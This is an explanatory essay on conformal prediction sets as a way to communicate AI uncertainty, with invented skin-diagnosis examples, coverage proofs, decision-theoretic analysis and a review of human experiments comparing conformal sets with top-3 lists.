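# Prediction sets as a way to communicate AI uncertainty, and their limits for open-ended outputs

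## What a prediction set is and how it is built

A prediction set is a list of possible answers that a model gives in place of a single answer. Statisticians build these sets to contain the right answer at a rate the user chooses beforehand, such as nine times out of ten. The length of the list indicates how uncertain the model is, since a model that strongly favours one answer gives a shorter list than one that can hardly tell several apart. The simplest use is classification, where the model chooses among fixed labels.

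An ordinary classifier returns only its best guess, which looks the same whether the model was nearly sure or very unsure. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a telehealth doctor who looks at a patient's photo of a skin condition alongside the output of a computer vision model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has three labels and assigns psoriasis (a chronic inflammation of the skin) a probability of 0.80, melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) 0.15 and eczema 0.05. The software could show the doctor only the top answer, "psoriasis", which gives no sign that melanoma is possible. It could show "psoriasis, 0.80", which leaves the doctor unable to tell how the remaining 0.20 is divided among other diagnoses. Or it could show the set {psoriasis, melanoma}, which includes the second most likely diagnosis but omits the probabilities.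 The first question is why the set includes melanoma but not eczema. How the doctor should act on the set is a later question, for decision theory.

### Why the model's own probabilities are not enough

The figure 0.80 is useful if the model is calibrated, meaning that the labels it gives a probability of 0.80 are correct 80% of the time. Neural networks are not automatically calibrated. Their probabilities are softmax values, which are the network's raw outputs rescaled to be positive and add up to one. This rescaling does not ensure that the probabilities match how often the network is right. Hullman and colleagues add that scarce or biased training data and particular design choices can make these values even less reliable.

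Researchers can correct a model's probabilities using held-out data. Stronger versions of this correction, meant to calibrate the probabilities within many overlapping groups of cases at once, need an impractical amount of data when there are even moderately many labels. Conformal prediction, the standard method for building prediction sets, uses the model's probabilities as a rough ranking of how well each answer fits, and guarantees only that the sets will contain the right answer at least as often as required.

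### The recipe

The rate at which prediction sets contain the correct answer is their coverage. Write X for the input, Y for its correct answer, C(X) for the set and α for the error rate that the user will tolerate. The promise is then

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

so that α = 0.1 asks for coverage of at least 90%. A program could keep this promise trivially by listing every label every time, so a useful method also has to keep its lists short.

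Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999, according to the history in Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Vovk had studied under the probabilist Andrey Kolmogorov, whose work on random sequences led to the idea of scoring how untypical a case looks. The general form of the method is slow because it refits the model for every candidate answer. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos, Vovk and others published split conformal prediction, which fits the model only once and is the version most practitioners now use.

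1. Train the model and then leave it alone. Set aside n further cases with known answers that the model never saw in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that says how badly a candidate answer y fits an input x according to the model. The usual choice in classification is one minus the probability that the model gives to y.
3. Compute the score of the correct answer in each calibration case, and sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
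4. Find the rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The score at that rank is the threshold.
5. For a new input, compute the score of every candidate answer. The answers that score at or below the threshold form the set.

If the calibration set has 99 skin photos with confirmed diagnoses and α is 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If that threshold is 0.88, a label enters the set when its score, one minus its probability, is at most 0.88, which means the model gives it a probability of at least 0.12. For the patient above, psoriasis scores 0.20, melanoma 0.85 and eczema 0.95, so the set is {psoriasis, melanoma}.

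The threshold depends on how well the model did on the 99 old photos. A threshold of 0.88 reflects rather poor performance, because it means the model gave the true diagnosis a probability below 0.12 in nine of them (ignoring ties). If the model had done better and the 90th score were 0.60, only labels with a probability of at least 0.40 would qualify, and the same patient would get {psoriasis}. If the 90th score were 0.96, all three labels would be included. A very low threshold can leave the set empty. At 0.15, for example, a label needs a probability of at least 0.85, which psoriasis doesn't reach. To avoid empty sets, some versions of the method always include at least one label.

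### Why the guarantee holds

The proof is short and assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. This holds for independent draws from one population and for draws without replacement from a finite pool of patients. The proof does not depend on any facts about skin, photos or neural networks.

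The new patient's correct diagnosis has a score, even though nobody knows the diagnosis yet. The set contains the diagnosis exactly when that score is at or below the threshold, which is the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. This happens exactly when at most 89 calibration scores are below the new score, so that it ranks among the lowest 90 of all 100 scores. Under exchangeability, and again assuming no ties, its rank is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. The chance that it ranks among the lowest 90 is therefore 90/100, so coverage is exactly 90%.

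The formula for the rank includes a "+1" because the new case counts as one of the pool. With 100 calibration cases, using the 90th smallest score as the threshold would give coverage of 90/101, slightly under 90%. The formula gives rank 91, which raises coverage to 91/101, slightly over 90%. In general, if no two scores tie, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the method overshoots very little when n is large. At α = 0.1 with fewer than nine calibration cases, the formula gives a rank above n, so the threshold becomes infinite and every set contains every label.

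The argument doesn't assume that the model is good, so the guarantee holds even for a terrible one. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are pure noise, each set is a random selection of labels, large enough to contain the right one at the promised rate but useless. The guarantee covers only how often the sets contain the right label on average. The score determines whether the sets are small and whether they are larger for harder cases.

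Scoring each label as one minus its probability gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones too often. A common alternative scores a label by adding its probability to those of all the more probable labels. This gives psoriasis a score of 0.80, melanoma 0.95 and eczema 1.00. The 0.88 threshold applies only to the first score, so the alternative needs a new threshold calculated from the calibration cases.

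Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. If the clinic calibrated on photos from one hospital's camera and patients now send pictures from their phones, the new scores may be higher than the old ones, in which case the rank argument fails. Hullman and colleagues list two families of repairs, both of which need information that the basic method does not. One weights the calibration cases using knowledge of how the data have shifted, and the other keeps adjusting the threshold based on recent misses.

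### What the 90% refers to

The guarantee applies to marginal coverage, the average over all cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example in which group A makes up 90% of the population and group B makes up 10%. The sets always contain the right answer for people in group A and never for people in group B. Marginal coverage is 90%, so the guarantee is met even though the sets are worthless for patients in group B.

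The doctor would like conditional coverage, meaning at least 90% coverage for patients like this one or, in the strictest form, for this exact input. The user can get coverage for each group, if the groups are known and few, by computing a separate threshold from each group's calibration cases. The rank argument then holds inside each group. This takes more data, since at α = 0.1 every group needs nine calibration cases of its own before its sets can exclude anything, and many more before the sets are stable.

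When inputs vary continuously, as measurements do, no method can guarantee the strict form without assumptions about the distribution. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, start from this known result and look for weaker guarantees that remain possible. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes that a method that met the strict condition for every distribution would have to return trivial sets. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give an example. A program that ignores the input, lists every answer with probability 0.9 and lists nothing with probability 0.1 has perfect conditional coverage. Intuitively, the strict guarantee is impossible because no calibration set contains a second patient with exactly the same measurements, so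 the data can't be used to verify the coverage rate for that patient alone.

The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn, but a real clinic draws one and keeps it. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive how much long-run coverage varies from one calibration set to another, under the slightly stronger assumption that the cases are independent draws from one distribution. If no scores are tied and (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, the coverage from a single calibration set follows a Beta distribution with mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For the 99 skin photos, the standard deviation is about three percentage points, so a clinic with an unlucky draw could have 87% coverage for as long as it used the same threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates report that coverage typically falls between 88% and 92% with 1,000 calibration cases, which they consider enough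 for most purposes.

The 90% therefore describes how often the procedure's sets contain the right answer over many cases, not the chance that a particular set does. The set {psoriasis, melanoma} either contains this patient's diagnosis or it does not, and the chance that it does, given everything visible in the photo, may be 99% or 50%. Hullman and colleagues compare reading the 90% as the chance for a single set to the familiar misreading of a 95% confidence interval, and they find applied papers that present split conformal prediction as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty. The mistake is easy to make because a doctor with one patient has little use for a long-run average and will naturally read the number as a statement about that patient.

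### Lists of fixed length

A simpler way to offer alternatives is the top-k list, which always shows the k most probable labels. For the patient above, a top-2 list would also read "psoriasis, melanoma". But it would still show two labels if the model gave psoriasis a probability of 0.99, or if the probabilities were nearly equal across labels, so its length doesn't indicate uncertainty. The user also can't choose the error rate in advance, only choose k and then measure how often the lists contain the right label.

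Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) compared fixed-length lists with conformal prediction sets on the same models in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. They fixed k = 3, measured the error rate of the three-label lists on calibration data, and used that rate as α for conformal prediction. The results on fresh test data were:

| Task | Labels | Coverage of top-3 lists | Coverage of conformal sets | Average size of conformal sets |
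|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of common objects from difficult viewpoints | 20 | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 10 | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Types of named entity in Wikipedia sentences | 10 | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

In the object and entity tasks, the conformal sets contained the correct label nearly as often as the fixed lists did, with well under two labels on average, because they were longer for hard cases and shorter for easy ones. The benefit is less clear in the emotion task, where the sets were only half a label shorter and part of that reduction came from coverage 2.6 points below that of the fixed lists.

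### From labels to text

Step 5 of the recipe goes through every candidate answer. The candidate space of an input is all the answers that could in principle be given to it, and the skin model has three. When the answer is a number, the space is infinite, but with a suitable score the prediction set is an interval that a program can compute directly, such as the model's prediction plus or minus the threshold.

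A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. Two runs on the same question can therefore give different answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The candidate space is every string the model could produce. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens, so no program can do what step 5 requires and score them all. Most of these strings are gibberish, and many of the rest are different wordings of the same answer.

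A model may be uncertain because the question allows several answers (ambiguity) or because the model does not know the answer (ignorance). This distinction matters more for open questions than for a choice among three labels. A model asked to name a city on the Danube can spread its probability over Vienna, Budapest and Belgrade without lacking any knowledge, because the question has many good answers. If it spreads its probability over five different years for the founding of a village school, it does not know the year. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) draws a closely related distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness inherent in how the data arise, and epistemic uncertainty, which is incomplete knowledge that more data or a better model can reduce. More training data cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty, but more information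 about the case at hand sometimes can. A blurred photo may fit psoriasis and melanoma equally well however many photos the model has seen, yet a biopsy would settle the diagnosis, much as a follow-up question can clarify a vague request.

Simeone and Romano review one way to tell ambiguity from ignorance, which is to compare several versions of a model that fit the training data about equally well. If two versions both give psoriasis and melanoma a probability of 0.5 each, their agreement points to ambiguity in the photo. If one version gives psoriasis a probability of 1 and the other gives melanoma a probability of 1, their disagreement points to ignorance. The averaged probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so a prediction set built from them with the same threshold would also be the same.

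## Theory: what a set tells someone who must decide

The doctor who sees {psoriasis, melanoma} beside her patient's photo still has to choose what to do. Suppose she can treat the patient for psoriasis or refer the patient urgently to a specialist. How good each action is depends on the true diagnosis. Decision theorists express this with a utility function u(a, y), which assigns a number to every pair of an action a and a true answer y. These are invented utilities for the clinic:

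| Action | If psoriasis | If melanoma | If eczema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat as psoriasis | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Refer urgently | 70 | 90 | 70 |

Referral takes time and causes worry, so treatment is better if the patient has psoriasis. The worst outcome is treating a melanoma as psoriasis.

### The case for sets

The standard rule is to maximise expected utility, the average of an action's utilities weighted by the probabilities of the diagnoses. The model's probabilities are 0.80 for psoriasis, 0.15 for melanoma and 0.05 for eczema. Treatment therefore has an expected utility of 0.80 × 100 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × 50 = 82.5, compared with 73 for referral, so the doctor should treat.

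That advice depends on the probabilities being accurate. If eczema stays at 0.05, referral becomes the better action once the probability of melanoma passes about 0.23. A model that gives melanoma 0.15 when 30% of such patients have it would lead the doctor to the wrong action. Coverage doesn't depend on accurate probabilities, which is the main argument for showing sets instead of probabilities.

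A set also lists the alternatives. Hullman and colleagues point out that without such a list, a telehealth doctor with only a few minutes may consider different conditions depending on which cases she has seen recently. Seeing "melanoma" in the set may prompt her to ask for a sharper photo, and a longer set shows her that the model can't determine the diagnosis. A full list of probabilities would do all this for three labels, but hardly anyone could take in such a list for a thousand.

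### When a set loses nothing

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, identify a kind of decision maker for whom a set can be as good as full knowledge of the probabilities. This person wants a floor under the outcome rather than a high average. A policy a(x) picks an action for each input x, and a second function ν(x), the utility certificate, states the utility promised for that input. The promise must hold in at least 1 − α of cases:

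P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

Among all policies and certificates that satisfy this condition, the decision maker wants the pair with the highest average promise. Financial analysts use a closely related risk measure called value at risk.

The first case is a doctor who knows nothing about the patient except the set and its coverage rate. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, if α is below 0.5, her best rule is max-min, which means she finds the worst utility of each action over the labels in the set and chooses the action whose worst utility is highest. For {psoriasis, melanoma}, the worst utility is 0 for treatment and 70 for referral, so she refers. The coverage guarantee doesn't rule out a clinic in which every patient with this set has melanoma. Coverage there would be 100%, and treatment would have a utility of 0 every time. A doctor who uses only the set can't tell whether she is in that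 clinic, so no rule based on the set alone can guarantee her a higher utility than max-min.

Their second theorem is more surprising, because it compares the set with complete knowledge of how inputs and answers are distributed. Even someone with that knowledge cannot achieve a higher average promise than a max-min decision maker who receives a suitably designed set. The proof builds the set from the best policy. For each input, put in exactly those labels for which the policy's action delivers the promised utility:

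C(x) = {y : u(a(x), y) ≥ ν(x)}.

The true answer is in this set exactly when the promise holds, so the set has coverage of at least 1 − α. Choosing the action with the best worst-case utility over the set (max-min) guarantees at least ν(x) for every label in it, because the policy's own action already achieves that. (If the set is empty, the label with the highest attainable utility can be added without harm.) Conversely, any set with the required coverage gives a valid promise, namely its max-min value, which holds whenever the set contains the true answer.

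The condition that the set is suitably designed matters because the shortest set is not the most useful one for the skin patient's decision. Suppose the model's probabilities for this patient are the true ones. Treatment is worth 100 with probability 0.80 and at least 50 with probability 0.85, while referral is always worth at least 70. The highest value that can be guaranteed is therefore 100 if the guarantee need only hold 80% of the time, and 70 if it must hold more often. The set for the first guarantee is {psoriasis}. The set for the second contains all three labels, since referral is worth at least 70 under each of them. The ordinary conformal set {psoriasis, melanoma} leaves out eczema, which lowers coverage by five percentage points without improving the worst case.

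The guarantee is also only marginal, meaning that it holds across patients overall and not for each one. If every patient had these same probabilities and α were 0.1, the best policy would treat half of them and refer the other half, perhaps splitting them by some irrelevant feature of the photo. The promise of 100 would fail for 20% of the treated half, or 10% of all patients, and the average promise would be 85, compared with 70 if everyone were referred. But 15% of the treated patients would have melanoma. A doctor who wants a guaranteed minimum for each patient would reject this policy, and the theorem doesn't provide an alternative. Kiyani and colleagues leave guarantees for each true diagnosis, or for each action taken, to future work.

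In practice nobody knows the true distribution. Risk-Averse Calibration, an algorithm from Kiyani and colleagues, therefore builds the sets from a model's probabilities and the user's utilities, then tunes a single number on calibration cases. Coverage requires only exchangeability, but the sets approach the best possible ones only as the model's probabilities approach the true ones. Inaccurate probabilities can therefore make the sets less useful, but not less safe. The sets also suit only the utilities used to build them. Calibrated probabilities, by contrast, serve anyone who maximises expected utility, whatever that person values. Kiyani and colleagues pose as an open question whether cautious users with different values could share one display in the same way.

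They tested Risk-Averse Calibration on chest X-rays with four possible findings and four actions, using utilities they drew up with AI assistance. Maximising expected utility with a recalibrated model led to no action for over 60% of the COVID-19 cases. Risk-Averse Calibration with α = 0.02 cut that share to under 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. Under their utilities, taking no action beats further testing only if the model gives a normal X-ray a probability above one half, so the recalibrated model must have misjudged most of the COVID-19 cases. The result therefore shows the value of caution when a model is weak on the cases that matter, but it is less informative about good models.

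### What the set drops

Suppose the model gives a second patient's photo probabilities of 0.70 for psoriasis, 0.25 for melanoma and 0.05 for eczema. With the threshold from the earlier example, this patient also gets {psoriasis, melanoma}, but referral now has the higher expected utility, at 75 against 72.5 for treatment. A doctor who maximises expected utility would choose different actions for the two patients, but she can't tell them apart from their sets. Printing the labels in order of probability wouldn't help, because psoriasis comes first for both.

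Hullman and colleagues offer a way to measure this loss. They score a display by how much it could improve the decisions of an ideal reader who knows how often each diagnosis occurs with each display and updates by Bayes' rule. They prefer this to counting correct diagnoses in hindsight, because a sensible decision can turn out badly by chance and some errors do far more harm than others.

Suppose a clinic sees the two kinds of patient equally often, and the probabilities are accurate. An ideal reader who sees the probabilities treats the first kind and refers the second, for an average utility of 78.75. An ideal reader who sees only the sets knows that 75% of these patients have psoriasis, 20% melanoma and 5% eczema, so she treats them all and averages 77.5, which is 1.25 points lower. A max-min doctor refers them all and averages only 74, but the utility never falls below 70.

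### Ways to act on a set

A doctor who has calibrated probabilities and no further knowledge, and who wants to maximise expected utility, has one best way to decide. Hullman and colleagues argue that a prediction set leaves the best way to decide underdefined, because it doesn't show which of its members are more credible. They formalise several strategies people might use instead, based partly on what participants in earlier studies said they did.

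Two of these strategies describe ideal readers. One knows exactly how photos relate to diagnoses, so she can work out the probabilities herself and doesn't need the set. Sets can therefore help only people who lack some of that knowledge. The other reader ignores the photo but knows the record of past sets and the diagnoses that followed. She doesn't need the 90% figure, because she can get the coverage rate for each particular set from the record. When there are many labels, however, most sets are rare, and the record contains too few examples of each to be reliable.

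In a second family of strategies, the person uses the set to check a judgement they already hold. The doctor starts from the general rates of the diagnoses in her clinic. She gives the set a probability of 1 − α and divides it among the members in proportion to those rates, then divides the remaining α among the labels outside the set in the same way. This violates Bayes' rule because it treats the average coverage rate as the probability that this particular set contains the right diagnosis, and because it treats the possible sets as if they never overlapped. In a variant, the doctor also extends belief to labels that resemble a member of the set. If she regards eczema as close to psoriasis, she in effect reads {psoriasis, melanoma} as {psoriasis, melanoma, eczema}.

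Other people use the set to narrow what they consider. One might drop every label outside it and treat the rest as equally likely. Another might follow max-min. A third might use the set to save effort. With a thousand possible labels, examining each one may take more attention than a correct answer is worth, so she uses the set to choose which to examine. Hullman and colleagues model this with rational inattention, an economic theory in which an agent subtracts the mental effort of acquiring information from its expected benefit.

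These strategies can lead to different actions from the same set. Suppose 54% of all the clinic's patients have psoriasis, 6% melanoma and 40% eczema, and that the record for patients with the set {psoriasis, melanoma} is 75%, 20% and 5%, as above. With α = 0.1 the strategies give:

| Strategy | Psoriasis, melanoma, eczema | Value of treating | Value of referring | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the record of past sets | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | 77.5 | 74 | Treat |
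| Divide 90% inside the set by clinic rates | 0.81, 0.09, 0.10 | 86 | 71.8 | Treat |
| Give members equal shares | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 50 | 80 | Refer |
| Max-min | none needed | 0 | 70 | Refer |
| Ignore the set and use clinic rates | 0.54, 0.06, 0.40 | 74 | 71.2 | Treat |

The doctor in the second row takes the same action as the ideal reader, but for a bad reason. Melanoma is rare in the clinic, so she gives it a probability of 0.09 and doesn't notice that the photo has made it much more likely than usual. If the record had shown melanoma in 30% of these patients, the ideal reader would have referred them, but she would still have treated them. The doctor who divides the probability equally instead overstates the risk of melanoma for everyone.

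### Knowledge the model lacks

Hospitals often keep a doctor in charge because they expect her to notice things the model cannot. Hullman and colleagues observe that the case for her judgement is weak if she has no information beyond the model's, because studies have long found that statistical predictions outperform clinicians on average under those conditions. The hospital might then get the best decisions from automation and keep her only because someone must be liable.

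If she does know more, the guarantee may not hold given what she knows. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients mention that the patch has been changing quickly, which the photo doesn't show. The sets could miss the diagnosis for half of these patients while overall coverage stayed at 90%. Private knowledge is by definition absent from the calibration data, so the clinic can't compute a separate threshold for these patients unless it records what they say.

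The objection applies equally to calibrated probabilities, which Hullman and colleagues address first. A melanoma probability of 0.15 may be right on average across all photos like this one but wrong for the patients among them who report a change. In the extreme case, the doctor's private information settles the diagnosis and the photo is uninformative, so a doctor who defers to the model discards all the useful information. In theory, the remedy is a predictor that stays calibrated given both the doctor's prediction and the model's. To build one, the clinic would have to collect doctors' predictions, and calibration requires more data as the number of classes grows.

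### Whether length measures uncertainty

Readers take a larger set to mean greater doubt. The usual measure of doubt is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p over the possible answers, which is zero when one answer is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Simeone and Romano review a result that connects set size to entropy for ideal sets, meaning the smallest sets that could be built from the true probabilities. If the ideal set for one input is at least as large as the ideal set for another at every error level α, then the first input's entropy is at least as high. This is because, for every k, the first input's k most probable answers have no more total probability than the second input's. This relation, called majorization, implies the ordering of entropies.

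The condition "at every error level" is strict. The first skin patient has an entropy of 0.88 bits and the second 1.08, but their ideal sets at α = 0.1 both have two labels. The difference appears only at other levels, such as α = 0.2, where {psoriasis} suffices for the first patient. Comparing sets at a single level can even rank two cases in the wrong order. A photo with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 has higher entropy than one with 0.55, 0.45 and 0, yet at 60% coverage its ideal set has one label and the other photo's has two. At 90% coverage, its set has three labels and the other's still has two. Real conformal sets add another source of mismatch between set size and entropy, because they are built from the model's probabilities, not the true ones.

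*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) criticises set size as a measure because it depends only on which side of one threshold each label falls. Conformal prediction also gives each label a p-value, (1 + k)/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration scores and k is how many of them are at least as high as the label's own score. The set at level α contains the labels whose p-values exceed α. If 12 of the clinic's 99 calibration scores are at least 0.85, melanoma's score for the first patient, and 19 are at least 0.75, its score for the second, then its p-values are 0.13 and 0.20. Both exceed 0.10, so melanoma is in both sets, and only the p-values show the difference between the patients.

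Chau and colleagues treat the whole list of p-values as describing a credal set, which is a family of probability distributions. The family contains every distribution that gives no group of labels a probability above the group's largest p-value. No distribution could meet this condition if every p-value were below 1, so they first raise the largest one to 1. Several summaries of the family are easy to compute. For example, the second-largest p-value equals the most that two distributions in the family can differ in the probability they give any event. Another summary, generalised Hartley nonspecificity, averages the logarithm of the prediction set's size over all error levels. If eczema has a p-value of 0.05 for both skin patients, this average is about 0.16 for the first and 0.23 for the second.

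In tests on four image datasets, a program declined the cases it rated most uncertain. The researchers measured its accuracy on the rest and averaged the results over different shares of declined cases. On this measure, the Hartley summary beat the best of three fixed-level set sizes by 0.85 to 1.86 percentage points. In another test, set size at α = 0.1 was no better than chance at detecting images unlike the training data, because the image model was so accurate that every set had one label once the researchers had filled the empty ones.

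The summaries compare less favourably with the model's plain probabilities. The Hartley summary beat the best simple probability measure by 1.2 points on one dataset and 0.14 on another, roughly tied with it on a third and did slightly worse on the fourth. With each of three other nonconformity scores that Chau and colleagues tried, one minus the top probability beat all their summaries in the accuracy test. The evidence for looking beyond the size of one set is therefore clearer than the evidence for preferring credal summaries to ordinary probabilities. The summaries also don't separate ambiguity from ignorance, because they combine variation in the answers, errors in the model and the limited number of calibration cases into one figure. For numerical answers, Chau and colleagues prove that under common constructions, summaries based only on the p-values are identical for every input.

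### Sets built by a person and a model together

If the doctor has knowledge that the model lacks, one response is to let her contribute before the software fixes the set. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, start from a set H(x) that the person proposes. The model then removes some labels and adds others, and the final set C(x) must be as small as possible on average while it meets two conditions:

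- If the person's set contains the right answer, the final set loses it with probability at most ε. They call such a loss counterfactual harm.
- If the person's set misses the right answer, the final set recovers it with probability at least 1 − δ. They call this complementarity.

They prove that, when the true probabilities p(y | x) are known, the best final set uses one score with two thresholds. It keeps a label the person proposed if 1 − p(y | x) ≤ b, and adds a label the person left out if 1 − p(y | x) ≤ a. In practice, the model's probabilities replace the true ones. The software computes b from the calibration cases where the person's set contained the right answer and a from the cases where it didn't, much as in ordinary conformal prediction.

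Suppose the doctor writes {psoriasis, eczema} for both skin patients, and calibration gives b = 0.97 and a = 0.80. Eczema scores 0.95, which is below b, so it stays, although the model alone would have dropped it. Melanoma scores 0.75 for the second patient, which is below a, so it is added. For the first patient it scores 0.85 and is left out, although the ordinary conformal set included it. The method minimises the set's length and ignores utilities, so a clinic worried about missing a melanoma would have to choose a smaller δ, which raises a.

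Noorani and colleagues tested the method on noisy photos of objects. At the highest noise level, sets of the two labels that annotators had chosen most often contained the right one 80% of the time. The joint sets reached 90% coverage with an average of 1.49 labels, while the model alone averaged 1.65 labels for about the same coverage. The 90% follows from the settings, ε = 0.05 and a recovery rate of 0.70, since 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.90. The paper lists the 0.70 as δ, but the coverage it reports fits only if 0.70 is 1 − δ. On synthetic patient records, where the "human" proposal was the single likeliest diagnosis from a rule-based system, joint sets with OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 91% coverage with an average of 1.59 diagnoses. With the weaker GPT-4o, they averaged 2.84 diagnoses for 90% coverage.

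No doctor took part in these tests, and none of the annotators was working with the model. The human sets came from old annotations, rule-based lists or true values with added noise. A real doctor might propose shorter sets once she learned that the model would add answers she left out, and then the calibration cases would no longer resemble the new ones. Noorani and colleagues address this with an online version that adjusts a threshold after each case. It brings the two error rates to their targets in the long run without assumptions about how people behave, but it needs the right answer each time, and a telehealth service may never receive the specialist's findings.

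Even with stable behaviour, the guarantees depend on whether the doctor's own set contains the diagnosis, which she can't observe. She therefore can't tell which of the two error rates applies to her patient. She also still has to choose an action from the final set.

### The reader as an assumption

All these results assume how the reader behaves. The max-min theorem describes what a doctor should do if she has a utility for every action under every diagnosis and cares about the promised minimum utility. It doesn't show that doctors have such utilities, or that they would compare worst cases under time pressure. The ideal reader's score is an upper limit for anyone with the same information, and real readers may score well below it with either display. A less informative display could even lead to better decisions if people misuse the more informative one. For example, someone who treats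 a probability of 0.80 as certainty might never refer a patient when shown the probability, but might refer some when shown a set that includes melanoma.

To learn which strategy people follow, Hullman and colleagues propose calculating how well each strategy would perform on a given task and comparing the results with participants' performance. They warn against generalising from a single experiment, since people may change strategy when the losses or the task change. The task must also be one where the strategies lead to different choices. In the clinic above, a doctor who refers every patient with the set {psoriasis, melanoma} could be following max-min or weighting the two diagnoses equally. Changing the utilities would show which. If referral were worth only 10 in every case, max-min would still choose it, because the worst outcome of treatment is worth 0, while equal weighting would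 choose treatment, which would average 50.

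## Experiments in which people choose from a known list of labels

Researchers have studied how people use prediction sets by asking participants to label photos or sentences, choosing each label from a fixed list. The researchers know the correct label for each item and randomly assign participants to different displays, so they can attribute differences in accuracy between the groups to the displays.

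Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, had people label small photos from 100 classes with the help of either conformal sets or a single best guess. People shown sets reported more trust in the model and found it more useful. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, say the experiment was probably too small to detect a difference in accuracy, with only 15 people per group. Cresswell and colleagues object that the experimenters picked photos by hand, partly to highlight cases where the best guess was wrong. This meant the photos were no longer exchangeable with the calibration set, so the coverage guarantee no longer applied. Babbar and colleagues also found that some sets were too long to be helpful. They proposed leaving some cases entirely to the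 person, which shortens the sets for the rest.

### Conformal sets against top-3 lists

Cresswell and colleagues ran a larger experiment and registered their main comparisons in advance. They used the object, emotion and entity tasks described earlier. CLIP ViT-L/14, a model that matches images to text, classified the objects. Two versions of the language model RoBERTa, each trained further for its task, classified the sentences in the emotion and entity tasks.

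The 450 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research, and 50 were assigned to each combination of task and display. One group in each task had no help, one saw the model's top-3 list, and one saw a conformal set calibrated to the same error rate as the list. Participants with lists or sets knew the coverage rate but not the model's probabilities or its ranking of the labels. Everyone practised on 20 examples, earned more for higher accuracy and saw the right answer after each response. In the task with object photos, the photos disappeared after 0.22 seconds to make that task harder.

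The table reports differences between groups as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two average accuracies divided by the typical spread among individuals. In the emotion task, for example, people scored 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with top-3 lists, a gap of 3.7 points, or a d of 0.4.

| Task | Accuracy of the model alone | Top-3 list over no help | Conformal set over no help | Conformal set over top-3 list |
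|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Entities | 91.1% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the 0.3 difference for top-3 lists in the object task. Sets didn't reliably save time. People with conformal sets were clearly faster than both other groups in the entity task. The unaided group was fastest in the emotion task, though no time difference outside the entity task was significant.

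In the emotion and entity tasks, people with conformal sets were still less accurate than the model's first choice, so an organisation that cared only about accuracy would have done better to use that label without human input. In the object task, every group was more accurate than the model, including people without help. But the model's weaknesses still affected people who used its sets. It did poorly on bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones, and people with sets tended to do worse on these classes than people without help.

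Conformal sets were shorter on average than top-3 lists, and their length varied with the model's uncertainty. Cresswell and colleagues credit both differences, but the comparison can't separate their effects. A shorter list helps even someone who ignores its length, because it contains fewer wrong labels to reject. An experiment could isolate the effect of signalling uncertainty by showing two groups the same sets and telling only one that longer sets mean the model is less certain, although people in the other group might work this out for themselves.

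Cresswell and colleagues ran two follow-up tests with another 150 people and reported the results without significance tests. In the emotion task, they kept the same model but lengthened the sets from an average of 2.49 labels to 2.77. People's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. They did about as well as before on sets of any given length, but fewer sets had just one label, where people are most accurate. This doesn't show whether people benefit from the shorter list or from the signal of confidence, since a one-label set is both the shortest possible list and the strongest signal of confidence.

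The other follow-up replaced the object model with a weaker version of CLIP whose top prediction was right only 61.1% of the time. Moving from the weaker to the stronger model helped people shown conformal sets far more than people shown top-3 lists, although coverage rose by a similar amount for both. The stronger model's conformal sets often contained just one label. The benefit of conformal sets over fixed lists therefore depends on the model often being confident and right.

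People with conformal sets chose a label from the set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time in the three tasks, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. People with top-3 lists chose from the list slightly more often than its coverage. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that, because conformal sets vary in length, people may use the length to judge when to trust a set. But the overall rates would also match if people rejected sets that contained the correct label as often as they chose from sets that didn't.

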